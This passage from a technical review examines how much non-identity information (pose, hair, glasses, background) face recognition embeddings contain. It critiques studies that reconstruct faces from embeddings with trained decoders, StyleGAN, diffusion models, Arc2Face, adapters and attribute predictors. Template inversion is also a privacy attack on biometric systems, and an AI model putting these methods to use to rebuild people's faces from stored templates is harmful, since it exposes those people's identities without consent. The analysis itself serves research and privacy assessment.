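They trained the decoder on VGGFace2, which has 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people in varied poses. The photographs average only 137 by 180 pixels, so many had to be enlarged to 224 by 224, which added no detail for the decoder to learn. Training ran for at most ten passes through the data and stopped early if the loss on held-out photographs had not improved for three passes.

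They tested on LFW and CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-resolution photographs with varied hairstyles, glasses and hats. LFW was collected with a detector for frontal faces, so strongly turned heads are rare. It is therefore a weak test of pose, because a decoder that always drew frontal faces would often be nearly right.

### What each loss contributes

Križaj and colleagues trained decoders with different combinations of losses to see which ones mattered. All these decoders used VGG-16 embeddings, with ResNet-50 as the perceptual network. Higher PSNR and SSIM and lower LPIPS indicate better reconstructions.

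| Losses | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, on the whole picture and the face | 18.76 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| All three, on the whole picture only | 18.44 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Pixel and gradient | 18.41 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Pixel and perceptual | 18.67 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Gradient and perceptual | 17.84 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Pixel only | 18.62 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Gradient only | 17.78 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
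| Perceptual only | 14.02 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Training with the pixel loss alone gives a PSNR within 0.14 decibels of the full combination. This is unsurprising, since PSNR is calculated from the same squared error that the pixel loss reduces. In theory the other losses should not improve PSNR, so the small gain from adding them probably comes from the details of training or from chance. Križaj and colleagues report one score for each combination and do not show how much scores vary when training is repeated.

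In Križaj and colleagues' table, the gradient and face losses each improve some measures and worsen others, although they conclude that every loss improves the reconstructions on all three. Adding the gradient loss to the pixel and perceptual losses raises SSIM from 0.59 to 0.63 but lowers PSNR from 18.67 to 18.44. Adding the losses on the face raises PSNR by 0.32 decibels but makes LPIPS slightly worse. They found the benefit of the face losses easier to see in the pictures, where the eyes, nose and mouth were clearer.

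The decoder trained with only the perceptual loss scores by far the worst, and its pictures look washed out. VGG-16's embeddings contain information about colour, since decoders trained with a pixel loss reproduced it much better from the same embeddings. The intermediate features of the perceptual network probably respond only weakly to overall colour, so the loss barely penalised colour errors. Someone who saw only this decoder's pictures might wrongly conclude that the recognition model discards colour.

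Križaj and colleagues found that pose, hats, hair and partly covered faces looked similar whichever losses they used. This is the most useful result for interpretation because it makes it unlikely that any one loss produced these features. But the decoders shared a design and training photographs, so they could all have learned the same correlations, such as the one between sex and hair length.

Križaj and colleagues also report no baseline PSNR, either for a picture that ignores the embedding, such as the average training face, or for reconstructions from swapped embeddings. It is therefore unclear how much of the 18.76 decibels comes from the embedding and how much comes from drawing a typical face in the middle of the picture.

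### Comparing VGG-16 with ResNet-50

Križaj and colleagues trained decoders for two recognition models, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and used each model in turn as the perceptual network, giving four pairings. When the same model fills both roles, the experiment is white-box, because training needs access to the recognition model's internal layers. Otherwise it is black-box.

| Recognition model | PSNR with VGG-16 as perceptual network | PSNR with ResNet-50 as perceptual network |
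|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 17.71 | 18.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.98 | 15.28 |

The choice of perceptual network changes the score by 0.3 to 0.7 decibels. ResNet-50 gives slightly higher scores for both recognition models, so white-box access brings no consistent advantage. The choice of recognition model matters much more. Reconstructions from VGG-16 embeddings score 2.7 to 3.2 decibels higher than those from ResNet-50 embeddings, so their squared error is roughly half as large. With ResNet-50 as the perceptual network, the typical pixel error is about 31 for VGG-16 embeddings and 44 for ResNet-50 embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 255.

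The score of 18.44 listed in this comparison for VGG-16 embeddings with ResNet-50 as the perceptual network is doubtful. Križaj and colleagues state that all four pairings use the complete loss, but this pairing scored 18.76 with the complete loss. It scored 18.44 without the losses on the face, and the listed SSIM and LPIPS values match that version too. Either all four pairings left out the face losses or only this one did. The 0.32-decibel difference is too small to affect the comparison between the recognition models.

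Reconstructions from VGG-16 embeddings match the pose, accessories and background of the original photographs much more closely than those from ResNet-50 embeddings. Križaj and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 largely removes this information, which would help explain why it recognizes faces better.

Saying that the embedding "largely removes" pose may be too strong, because squared error makes weak information look absent. If head angles average zero and the best linear estimate from the embedding explains 25% of their variance, the estimates for heads turned by 30 degrees would average only 7.5 degrees. The decoder averages pictures rather than angles, but the effect is similar, so a nearly frontal reconstruction can come from an embedding that still contains usable information about pose.

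It is also unclear which difference between the recognition models is responsible. ResNet-50 was trained with a softmax loss alone, whereas VGG-16 was trained further with a triplet loss. ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers and VGG-16's has 4,096. ResNet-50's embedding comes from global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the picture. VGG-16's comes from a fully connected layer, after earlier layers have given each position its own weights, which could make it easier to preserve where things are. The decoder is also an inverted VGG network, so it might suit VGG-16 embeddings better.

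The training data probably differ as well. Križaj and colleagues say that both models were trained on VGGFace2, but the code of the public software package they took the models from suggests otherwise. In the copy published as Hugging Face's *VGGFace models for Keras*, the VGG-16 model distinguishes 2,622 people and the ResNet-50 model 8,631. Only the ResNet-50 figure matches VGGFace2's training set, which has 8,631 people according to UCF's *VGG & VGG2*. The package's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *keras-vggface*, also links VGG-16 to a 2015 paper and ResNet-50 to a 2017 paper.

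If so, the decoders for ResNet-50 learned mainly from embeddings of people in ResNet-50's training set. A recognition model usually produces more tightly clustered embeddings for people in its training set than for others, so these decoders would have had less variation in pose or background to learn from. The people in the LFW test photographs may have been new to both models. ResNet-50 could then appear to discard more non-identity information about new people than it does.

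Isolating the cause would require recognition models that differ in only one respect. Allakhverdov and colleagues came closer by comparing SigLIP and SigLIP2, which they describe as differing only in their training objective. For faces, this would mean training the same backbone on the same photographs with different losses, taking the embedding from the same layer, and training an identical decoder for each version.

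### Training loss and embedding size

Križaj and colleagues tried to vary the training loss separately. They compared reconstructions from two ResNet-50 models, one trained with softmax and the other with ArcFace, which adds a margin to pull each person's embeddings closer together. Pose, lighting, expression and glasses remained visible with ArcFace. The reconstructions differed mainly in how clearly they showed accessories and the outline of the face. ArcFace's margin therefore does not eliminate non-identity information, which agrees with the wide angles that Deng and colleagues measured between photographs of the same person.

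This comparison may not isolate the loss either. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues reused the trained decoders in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*. They describe the ArcFace model as a 32-layer network trained on CASIA and the softmax model as a 50-layer network trained on VGGFace2. If these are the networks from the original comparison, they differ in depth and training data as well as in loss.

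Plesh and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the loss affects how embeddings are arranged more than the backbone does. They averaged the embeddings of photographs taken under each lighting angle and plotted the averages on a two-dimensional map, preserving the distances between them as well as possible. The maps for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained with softmax, looked similar, with separate paths for light from the left and from the right. The map for the ArcFace model was roughly circular. But the three models produced similar maps for pose and for expression, so any effect of the loss did not extend to every property. The ArcFace model's different training data could also have shaped its map.

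To test the effect of embedding size, Križaj and colleagues compared reconstructions from two VGG-16 embeddings. One was the usual vector of 4,096 numbers from a fully connected layer, and the other had 512 numbers, obtained by averaging the output of the last convolutional layer over all positions. The reconstructions were of similar quality, but those from the shorter embedding had fewer artefacts.

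This result makes small embedding size and averaging over positions less likely explanations for ResNet-50's lower scores. The shorter VGG-16 embedding is a quarter the size of ResNet-50's and also comes from averaging over positions. If either were enough to remove most information about pose and background, reconstructions from the shorter embedding should have looked much worse. The result does not rule these explanations out, because the shorter embedding is taken before the fully connected layers can discard anything, and the extra information available there might compensate for what the averaging loses. Križaj and colleagues also compared the two VGG-16 embeddings by eye, without reporting scores.

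### Comparison with earlier decoders

Križaj and colleagues report that their decoder "consistently" achieves higher PSNR than two methods from security research. They compared all four pairings with the published results on twelve LFW photographs, six for each method, and their decoder scored higher in 47 of the 48 comparisons. Twelve photographs are too few to estimate typical performance, particularly since the other researchers had chosen them to illustrate their papers.

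The exception was one photograph, for which the rival method scored 16.38 and the decoder for VGG-16 embeddings with VGG-16 as the perceptual network scored only 10.58. A decoder that used ResNet-50 as the perceptual network instead scored 19.48. Both decoders received the same embedding, so it contained the information needed for a good reconstruction. Unless 10.58 is a misprint, the first decoder failed to use that information. A single bad reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the recognition model discarded something.

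The rival method here, from *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017), uses a decoder trained on FaceNet embeddings, so the comparison changes the recognition model as well as the decoder. Its reconstructions of the six photographs average 12.5 decibels. The Deep Face Decoder averages 17.8 and 19.4 with VGG-16 embeddings, depending on the perceptual network, but only 14.4 and 14.5 with ResNet-50 embeddings. Switching from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 lowers the Deep Face Decoder's average by more than its remaining lead over the older method. Much of its apparent advantage could come from VGG-16 embeddings being easier to invert than FaceNet's. A fair test would train both decoders on embeddings from the same recognition model.

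### Newer recognition models

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are old for face recognition models, and VGG-16 is also weak. It rejects about a fifth of the same-person pairs in LFW at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The four newer models in *SCOUT* rejected only 0.20% to 0.33% of same-person pairs, although at a more lenient false accept rate of 1%. Much of what the Deep Face Decoder shows for VGG-16 may not apply to models like these.

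The method itself does carry over to the four models. SCOUT trains a Deep Face Decoder for each, which takes about a day on a single graphics card. Two are residual networks of 50 and 100 layers, and the other two are transformers. All four use margin-based losses, as ArcFace does, and produce embeddings of 512 numbers from aligned 112-by-112-pixel crops. This removes several of the differences that complicate the comparison between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, though the models still differ in backbone, exact loss and training data.

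SCOUT uses these decoders to show the effects of editing an embedding, for example to make a person look bald. It does not report how closely the unedited reconstructions match the original photographs or compare the models on pose or background. Those measurements would show whether newer recognition models continue the trend that Križaj and colleagues saw between VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Since the decoders already exist, someone would mostly need to run them on photographs with known poses and backgrounds, and on swapped embeddings as a baseline.

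## Decoders built on a pretrained image generator

The Deep Face Decoder is trained from scratch, so it has to learn to generate faces as well as interpret embeddings. Other decoders use a generator that already produces realistic faces and train only the part that controls it. Their images are much sharper, but the added sharpness comes from the generator and doesn't show how much information the embedding contains.

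An embedding can steer a generator in several ways. A small network can convert the embedding into the generator's internal code. A diffusion model can receive the embedding as an extra input while it removes noise. If a generator already accepts vectors from another image encoder, a single matrix can be enough to convert face embeddings into vectors it can use.

### A learned map into StyleGAN

StyleGAN, a widely used generator of realistic faces, works in two steps. Its mapping network turns a random vector into an intermediate code, and its synthesis network turns that code into a picture. In *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023) kept the synthesis network fixed and trained a new mapping network with only two layers. This network turns an embedding and eight random numbers into an intermediate code.

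The correct code for a real photograph is unknown, so the training compares pictures instead of codes. For a photograph x and its reconstruction x̂, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖F(x) − F(x̂)‖²

The first term is the pixel loss, and the second is the identity loss, which compares the embeddings that a recognition model F produces for the two pictures. Neither term keeps the codes within the range StyleGAN normally uses, and outside that range the synthesis network may produce an image that does not look like a face. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel therefore added a critic, a network that learns to distinguish the new codes from StyleGAN's own, and trained the mapping network to produce codes that the critic cannot distinguish.

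They tested each part by removing it and measuring how often ArcFace matched the reconstruction of an LFW photograph to the right person, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The complete method reached 86.8%. Without the pixel loss, the rate was 80.7%. Without the identity loss, it was 0.07%, about what one would expect for pictures of strangers, and without the critic it was 0.02%. All these decoders received embeddings from the same recognition model, so the failures are not evidence of what ArcFace encodes.

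Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel nevertheless concluded that hair and the general shape of the face are "not well-encoded" in embeddings. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most influence a network's output. In the reconstructions, it mostly highlighted the eyes, nose and lips as the regions that made the embeddings similar to the originals. But if a reconstruction has the wrong hair, the hair can't be what makes its embedding similar, whether or not the original embedding contains information about hair. A region with little influence can also leave information in the embedding that a better decoder could recover.

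Anderson and Martinetz (2025), in *Revealing Unintentional Information Leakage in Low-Dimensional Facial Portrait Representations*, used a similar design to reconstruct portraits from vectors of just 32 or 40 numbers, which supposedly describe only a few facial attributes. Vectors this short leave most of the picture undetermined, so the method relied on the frozen StyleGAN to bias the output strongly towards realistic portraits. Anderson and Martinetz also noticed that decoders trained only to match FaceNet's embedding of the original photograph could reproduce parts of its pose or background. This loss does not directly reward reproducing the background, so FaceNet's embedding probably varies somewhat with the background.

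### A diffusion model steered by the embedding

Kansy and colleagues train their diffusion decoder from scratch, so it learns to generate images and to follow the embedding at the same time. One fully connected layer converts the embedding into a vector, which the decoder adds to its internal signal for the current noise level. This combined signal reaches blocks throughout the network, so the embedding can influence the image at every step. They train the decoder on 69,000 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of high-quality portraits without identity labels. In 10% of the training examples, they replace the embedding with zeros so that the network also learns to make predictions without an embedding, which guidance requires.

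To test the likenesses, they replaced one photograph in each same-person pair of a benchmark with its reconstruction. With reconstructions from embeddings by InsightFace, a publicly available recognition model, ArcFace classified 99.20% of the LFW pairs correctly, compared with 99.83% for real photographs. FaceNet classified 96.02% correctly with the same reconstructions and 99.65% with real photographs. For reconstructions from FaceNet embeddings, accuracy was higher with FaceNet (98.98%) than with ArcFace (97.65%). The measured quality of a likeness therefore depends partly on which recognition model is used to test it.

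### Why realism is weak evidence

A second diffusion model enlarges the decoder's pictures from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256 pixels without receiving the embedding. Even convincing detail that appears only at the higher resolution, such as individual eyelashes, comes from what this second model learned about faces in training.

The usual measure of realism doesn't detect such inventions. FID (Fréchet inception distance) passes a set of real photographs and a set of generated pictures through an image classifier, and summarises the activations for each set by their mean μ and covariance Σ:

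FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance. It does not compare each reconstruction with its original, so pairing every reconstruction with the wrong person would not change it.

Realism can even get worse as likeness improves. When Kansy and colleagues raised the guidance factor s from 1 to 2 for InsightFace embeddings, FID worsened from 6.8 to 8.5, while accuracy on LFW, measured with ArcFace, rose from 98.4% to 99.2%. However, guidance reduces variety, which worsens FID just as a lack of realism does. The FID scores may also be too favourable, because they were computed using 10,000 photographs from the decoder's training set.

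### Comparing five recognition models

Because the method works in the black-box setting, researchers can easily train a decoder for each of several recognition models. In their supplement, Kansy and colleagues did this for AdaFace, ArcFace, FaceNet, FROM and InsightFace. They then used the decoders to reconstruct photographs of two people with varied poses, expressions, lighting and coverings. The decoders shared the same design and training photographs, so differences between the reconstructions should mostly reflect the recognition models and the data used to train them.

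Several of the embeddings clearly contained non-identity information:

- **Pose.** Reconstructions from ArcFace and FROM embeddings had similar poses to the originals for both people. Those from InsightFace embeddings did so for one of them.
- **Expression.** ArcFace and AdaFace seemed to preserve an expression of the first person, and InsightFace seemed to preserve expressions of the second.
- **Hats.** The reconstructions commonly showed a hat when the person in the photograph wore one. FROM's designers built it to mask out features corrupted by coverings, but it appeared no more robust to hats and sunglasses than the other models.

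Kansy and colleagues also shifted embeddings along directions that separate photographs with and without a given property. This turned the head somewhat for ArcFace, FROM and InsightFace, and changed the smile within a small range for all five models. Hair colour also changed.

Kansy and colleagues based these findings on visual inspection and offer them as hypotheses to test by measurement. FaceNet is not among the models that visibly preserved pose, but its embeddings may still contain some pose information, since Anderson and Martinetz saw traces of pose when they trained with FaceNet.

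One measurement also suggests that embeddings contain pose and expression. Kansy and colleagues trained another decoder that receives these two properties as separate inputs alongside the InsightFace embedding. Its pictures seemed to preserve identity about as well, but their average ArcFace distance from the originals rose from 0.247 to 0.302. The researchers suggest that most recognition models encode pose and expression, so a picture that differs in them gets a more distant embedding even when it preserves identity.

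The five models also differ in how compactly they store a face. Kansy and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which embeddings vary most, then kept only the top ones and decoded the result. For FaceNet, as few as 64 of the 512 directions preserved the apparent identity, whereas AdaFace needed all 512. The first direction mainly reflected age.

### Arc2Face and its training data

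In *Arc2Face*, Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024) started from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text. They always give its text encoder the same phrase, "photo of a person", with a placeholder before the last word. They then replace the placeholder's vector with the ArcFace embedding, padded with zeros from 512 numbers to the 768 of a word vector. They fine-tuned the text encoder and the image network on photographs and their embeddings, so that the system generates images from the embedding instead of a description.

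FFHQ was too small for this purpose. In a preliminary experiment with a simpler model, training on its 70,000 photographs preserved identity poorly. Training on about 4 million photographs of 200,000 people from WebFace42M, a face recognition dataset, worked much better. A decoder trained on photographs of too few people can therefore miss identity information that the embedding contains. Kansy and colleagues' results show that training on FFHQ is enough to get most reconstructions past a matching threshold, so its small size probably makes the likenesses less close.

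The main training set for Arc2Face has about 21 million photographs of a million people. The original crops are only 112 by 112 pixels, so Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues used GFPGAN, a network that restores faces, to enlarge them to 448 by 448. GFPGAN adds plausible detail that isn't in the original crops, and Arc2Face partly learned to reproduce that detail.

The crops are also tight, with little room for hair or background. Arc2Face learned to generate more complete portraits in a final round of training on FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, which together have about 100,000 photographs. It therefore had far fewer examples of how embeddings relate to hair and background than to facial features, which may partly explain any errors in the hair it generates.

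### Linear adapters

Arc2Face accepts embeddings from only one recognition model. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024) connected six other recognition models to Arc2Face with linear adapters. Each adapter is a single 512-by-512 layer that takes another model's embedding of a photograph and predicts the embedding that Arc2Face's recognition model would produce. Training an adapter requires both models' embeddings of each photograph but no identity labels.

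With 500 training photographs, 89.3% of the reconstructions from one ArcFace model's embeddings matched the right person on LFW, again at a false accept rate of 0.1%. With 10,000 photographs, 95.7% did. This ArcFace model had different training data from the one inside Arc2Face, so the two models must arrange faces in similar ways, apart from a linear transformation.

Match rates like these can exceed the rate for real photographs. For RepVGG, another of the six models, 67.1% of reconstructions matched, compared with only 58.1% of real same-person pairs. This is probably because the test compares each reconstruction with the embedding it came from, whereas a real pair consists of two different photographs.

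The failures are harder to interpret. Some reconstructions showed the person at the wrong age or with a different apparent ethnicity, and extreme poses and expressions also caused errors. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues suggest that the embedding may not capture enough detail about certain attributes, but the adapter could also be responsible, because it only learns to predict another recognition model's embedding. If that second model discards pose, the adapter isn't trained to preserve it, even if the first model recorded it. Missing information is an especially doubtful explanation for the age errors, since age was the main source of variation in the embeddings that Kansy and colleagues analysed.

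An adapter sometimes produces a vector unlike those Arc2Face was trained on, and the resulting picture has visible artefacts. This failure is easier to spot than an error in age, which leaves the face looking normal.

### One matrix into a general-purpose generator

Rubab and colleagues tried the same idea with generators that have no special training on faces. They chose Kandinsky 2.2 and Stable unCLIP, which draw pictures from the vectors of two different versions of CLIP. For each training photograph i, they computed the face embedding aᵢ and the CLIP vector cᵢ, and then found the matrix that best predicts one from the other by least squares:

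W* = argmin_W Σᵢ ‖(aᵢ − μₐ)W − (cᵢ − μ_c)‖²

Here μₐ and μ_c are the averages of the two kinds of vector over the training photographs. A new embedding a is converted by subtracting the first average, multiplying by the matrix and adding the second average:

c̃ = (a − μₐ)W* + μ_c

The generator then uses c̃ in place of the photograph's CLIP vector. Computing W* takes a few seconds, and the recognition model, CLIP and the generator stay unchanged.

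Squared error favours averages here too. If an embedding provides no linear information about some part of the CLIP vector, the best prediction for that part is its average over the training photographs. The generator will probably turn an average vector into a sharp, typical face instead of a blur, so the missing information leaves no visible sign.

Rubab and colleagues computed the matrix from 3,500 photographs of 350 people in CFP, a set of celebrity photographs, and tested it on 1,500 photographs of 150 other people in the set. They did this for four recognition models: convolutional versions of ArcFace and AdaFace, a transformer version of AdaFace, and KPRPE, another transformer.

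They used CLIP to classify each original and reconstruction by seven attributes: gender, age band, glasses, beard, expression, hair shade and baldness. For glasses, for example, CLIP tests whether the picture is closer to "a person wearing eyeglasses" or "a person without eyeglasses". The score is the share of these classifications that match between the original and the reconstruction. The table gives the range of average scores across both generators and, for converted embeddings, all four recognition models. Identity similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction, measured with ArcFace and AdaFace.

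| Vector given to the generator | Attribute agreement | DINOv2 similarity | FID | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph's own CLIP vector | 83–87% | 0.68–0.69 | 57–58 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Face embedding converted with W* | 76–83% | 0.54–0.59 | 64–81 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Face embedding converted with a random matrix | 60–63% | 0.38–0.42 | 148–190 | 0.00–0.05 |
| Face embedding without conversion | 58–61% | 0.01–0.02 | 284–326 | 0.01–0.05 |

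### What the controls rule out

Giving the generator the photograph's own CLIP vector shows how well it does with the correct input. Even then, 13% to 17% of the attribute judgements disagree, because of the generator or errors in CLIP's judgements. Therefore, not all the disagreement in reconstructions from converted embeddings comes from the recognition models.

Rubab and colleagues also tested whether the generators could use face embeddings without a learned conversion. They adjusted only the length and scale of each embedding to fit, and the generators produced images that were not faces. Face embeddings therefore cannot replace the generators' usual input vectors without a learned conversion.

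The random matrix, which has the same shape as W* but contains no learned relationship, tests whether any plausible face would agree with the originals equally often. It produces a generic face that agrees with the originals on about 60% of the attributes. Converted embeddings close 70% to 86% of the gap between this baseline and the photograph's own CLIP vector, so the reconstructions must contain information about the individual photographs. The random matrix's pictures are plausible individually but score badly on FID as a set, probably because they are almost all the same.

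The converted embeddings also rank between the random matrix and the true CLIP vectors when the pictures are evaluated with DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder that isn't used to produce them. The result therefore doesn't depend on using CLIP for the evaluation.

The controls cannot show which attributes the embedding records separately, because some attributes are correlated, as sex and hair length are. An embedding that recorded only sex and age would probably beat the random matrix on beards, baldness and hair shade. An average over seven attributes can also hide a complete failure on one of them. If one person in ten wears glasses, a decoder that never draws glasses is right about them 90% of the time. Scoring each attribute separately would help, as would a control that swaps embeddings between people of the same sex and similar age.

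Rubab and colleagues also tested attributes without generating images. They converted embeddings of CelebA photographs into CLIP vectors and searched them with 22 descriptions, such as "a person wearing eyeglasses". They scored the results by mean average precision, which is 1 when all the matching photographs come first. With the smallest CLIP model, the score was 0.54 for the best recognition model, 0.56 for CLIP's own vectors and 0.20 for a random matrix. This test avoids details that the generator gets wrong or invents, but its score, too, is an average that may benefit from correlations between attributes.

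The study did not score pose or background. CFP may not have offered much of a test of pose, because the profile views may be missing. The dataset has ten frontal and four profile photographs of each person, and the study used 5,000 photographs, an average of exactly ten per person. LPIPS, which compares pictures location by location, suggests that the generators reproduced little of the original layout. With Kandinsky, it averaged 0.584 for the random matrix, about 0.57 for converted embeddings and 0.538 for the true CLIP vectors (lower is better). Even the true CLIP vectors produced reconstructions only slightly closer to the original than a generic face was.

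### Why the faces show the wrong person

The reconstructions have many of the right attributes, but a recognition model does not match them to the right person. Their average identity similarity to the originals is between 0.04 and 0.16, compared with about 0.5 for two real photographs of the same person and 0.08 for photographs of different people. Rubab and colleagues attribute this to the generators, because even images generated from the original photograph's own CLIP vector have a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.17.

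On its own, that comparison could also mean that CLIP vectors contain little identity information, but another of their experiments makes this less likely. They matched each converted embedding to the closest of CLIP's vectors for the names of 500 celebrities. The match was correct for 63.0% of photographs with the transformer version of AdaFace and 16.7% with ArcFace, compared with 88.7% for CLIP's own image vectors and 0.2% by chance. So a good deal of identity information survived the conversion, at least for well-known people. The experiment used a smaller version of CLIP than the generators do, so it does not settle the matter completely.

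AdaFace and ArcFace differ greatly in naming but have similar attribute scores. To test whether architecture explained the naming difference, Rubab and colleagues compared transformer and convolutional versions of AdaFace trained with the same loss and data. The convolutional version named only 24.7% correctly. Its embeddings may not contain less identity information, since CLIP's image encoder is also a transformer and a linear map between two transformers may lose less.

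For reference, they also gave ArcFace embeddings to Arc2Face, which was trained on millions of faces. Its pictures had an identity similarity of 0.24 measured with ArcFace and 0.28 with AdaFace, higher than with either general-purpose generator. Their attribute agreement was 81%, within the range for converted embeddings. Changing the generator therefore made a large difference to identity similarity but little to attribute agreement. Someone who saw only the Kandinsky pictures could wrongly conclude that face embeddings record glasses and hair better than identity.

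### Where identity can be recovered

George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, compared recognition models with four encoders built for other purposes: CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3, and SSCD, which detects copied images. They tried four reconstruction methods on each model and checked whether recognition models matched the reconstructed face to the original. Depending on the method, 67% to 100% of reconstructions from recognition embeddings matched, compared with zero or a few percent for the other encoders with every method.

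The other encoders may still retain identity information. George and colleagues also trained a linear projection to bring together vectors from photographs of the same person, and tested it on people outside its training set. On CelebA, at a false accept rate of 0.01%, it accepted up to 94% of same-person pairs for ArcFace, 20% for CLIP, and between 6% and 10% for the other three encoders. CLIP's rate is about 2,000 times what chance would give, so its vectors contain identity information that none of the four reconstruction methods could turn into a reliable likeness. George and colleagues caution that reconstruction can fail because of the generator or the computing budget, so a failure does not prove that a vector lacks identity information.

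They also compared how much each encoder relies on the face and on its surroundings, by covering equal areas of each and measuring how far the similarity between two photographs fell. Covering the face had the larger effect for recognition models, while the two effects were about equal for the other encoders. Recognition embeddings thus depend more on the face than on its surroundings, but the background still affects them, and a decoder might be able to use that effect.

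## Checking the picture with attribute predictors and distances

A reconstruction that shows a woman wearing glasses does not establish whether her embedding contains any information about glasses, how much the glasses changed the embedding, or whether that change affects which photographs the system matches to her. Each question needs its own measurement. An attribute predictor, a small network trained to read one property directly from the embedding, can show that the information is present. Distances between embeddings show how much the property changes the embedding. To test whether the property affects matching, researchers have to change it and see whether the system's decisions change.

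### Predicting smiles, hats and glasses

Predicting an attribute is simpler than drawing a whole face, as a decoder must, and the accuracy expected from guessing is easy to calculate. Li and colleagues trained predictors on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. They used separate networks for smiling, hats and glasses, each with three fully connected layers. A fourth network predicted the positions of 68 facial landmarks, and a fifth predicted the colour histogram, which records how many pixels fall into each of ten brightness ranges for red, green and blue.

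All five networks received only the embedding. Li and colleagues ran the experiment once with a model trained on VGGFace2 and once with an ArcFace model.

| Property | VGGFace2 embedding | ArcFace embedding | Photograph | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (accuracy) | 91.0% | 81.7% | 92% | 50.4% |
| Hat (accuracy) | 99.0% | 96.7% | 99% | 96.7% |
| Glasses (accuracy) | 99.7% | 96.7% | 99% | 94.0% |
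| Landmarks (error) | 9.3% | 7.3% | 8.2% | 11% |
| Colour histogram (error) | 2.68 | 2.45 | 0 | 2.97 |

The baseline always gives the more common answer or, for landmarks and histograms, the average. The landmark error is a percentage of the distance between the eyes. The histogram error is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far pixels would have to shift between brightness ranges to turn the predicted histogram into the true one.

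Smiling gives the clearest result. About half the photographs show a smile, so guessing would be right about half the time, but the predictors were right 91.0% and 81.7% of the time. Li and colleagues found that even subtle smiles could be predicted, and that some faces wrongly classified as smiling had smile-like wrinkles around the mouth.

Hats appear in only 3.3% of the photographs. A predictor would get the ArcFace score of 96.7% by never reporting a hat, so the score provides no evidence that the embedding contains information about hats. With VGGFace2 embeddings, the error rate fell from 3.3% to 1.0%, so those embeddings do contain some information about hats.

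Li and colleagues call it remarkable that the predictors matched or beat methods that work from the photograph. For smiling, hats and glasses, they compared the predictors with results published with CelebA in 2015. An embedding cannot contain more information about glasses than the photograph it came from, so when a predictor gets 99.7% from the embedding and another network gets 99% from the photograph, the second network must have failed to use some of the information in the photograph. The same applies to landmarks, where the ArcFace predictor beat a simple image network that Li and colleagues trained themselves. A predictor can therefore match these networks even if the embedding has lost information.

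### What landmarks and colours measure

The predictors reduced the landmark error by 15% with VGGFace2 embeddings and 34% with ArcFace embeddings. ArcFace embeddings predict landmarks better but smiles worse, so neither model retains more of every kind of non-identity information.

Some of the improvement could come from identity. Landmarks move when someone turns their head or smiles, but they also depend on the shape of the face. Li (2024) acknowledges this overlap in *Reconstruction meets Recognition*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, but treats landmarks as non-identity information because pose and expression cause most of their variation. A stricter test would predict how the landmarks in each photograph differ from that person's average, so that knowing who is in the picture would not help.

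The improvement for colour histograms is small, at 10% for VGGFace2 and 18% for ArcFace. Li and colleagues chose histograms to test for traces of the background and lighting, but a histogram counts every pixel in the crop, including skin and hair. Even an embedding that recorded only skin tone and hair colour would probably give better predictions than the average histogram. The predictor had just eight neurons in each layer, so it may have missed some information, although Li and colleagues found that a very small network worked best.

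### Whether the predictors had seen the people before

Li and colleagues used 188,000 photographs for training and 15,000 for testing, but do not say whether any person appears in both sets. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person. If they divided the photographs at random, a typical person in the test set would also have about 18 photographs in the training set.

A predictor could then do well by recognising people. If a man wears glasses in most of his training photographs, the predictor can learn to predict glasses for any embedding close to his, even if the embedding does not record whether he is wearing them in a given photograph. This problem affects glasses and hats more than smiling, because most people smile in some photographs and not in others.

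Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, avoided the problem by testing on people who were not in the training set. They predicted the 40 CelebA attributes and 73 attributes of LFW photographs from FaceNet embeddings (128 numbers) and ArcFace embeddings (512 numbers). They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on photographs with the attribute and the accuracy on those without it. A predictor that always gives the more common answer scores 50%, however rare the attribute is. The table shows some of their results on CelebA.

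| Property | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Glasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Blurry photograph | 74.3% | 68.2% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

The predictors could detect glasses, hats and smiles in people who were not in their training data. The hat result also suggests that Li and colleagues' predictor missed information that ArcFace embeddings contain, though the two studies may have used different versions of ArcFace.

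For smiling, the ArcFace scores in the two studies differ by 10 percentage points. The choice of measure cannot explain this, because accuracy and balanced accuracy are nearly the same when half the photographs show a smile. Having the same people in the training and test sets could have helped Li and colleagues' predictor. Training a separate network for smiling could also have helped, whereas Terhörst and colleagues trained a single network to predict all the attributes of a dataset.

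### When a predictor fails

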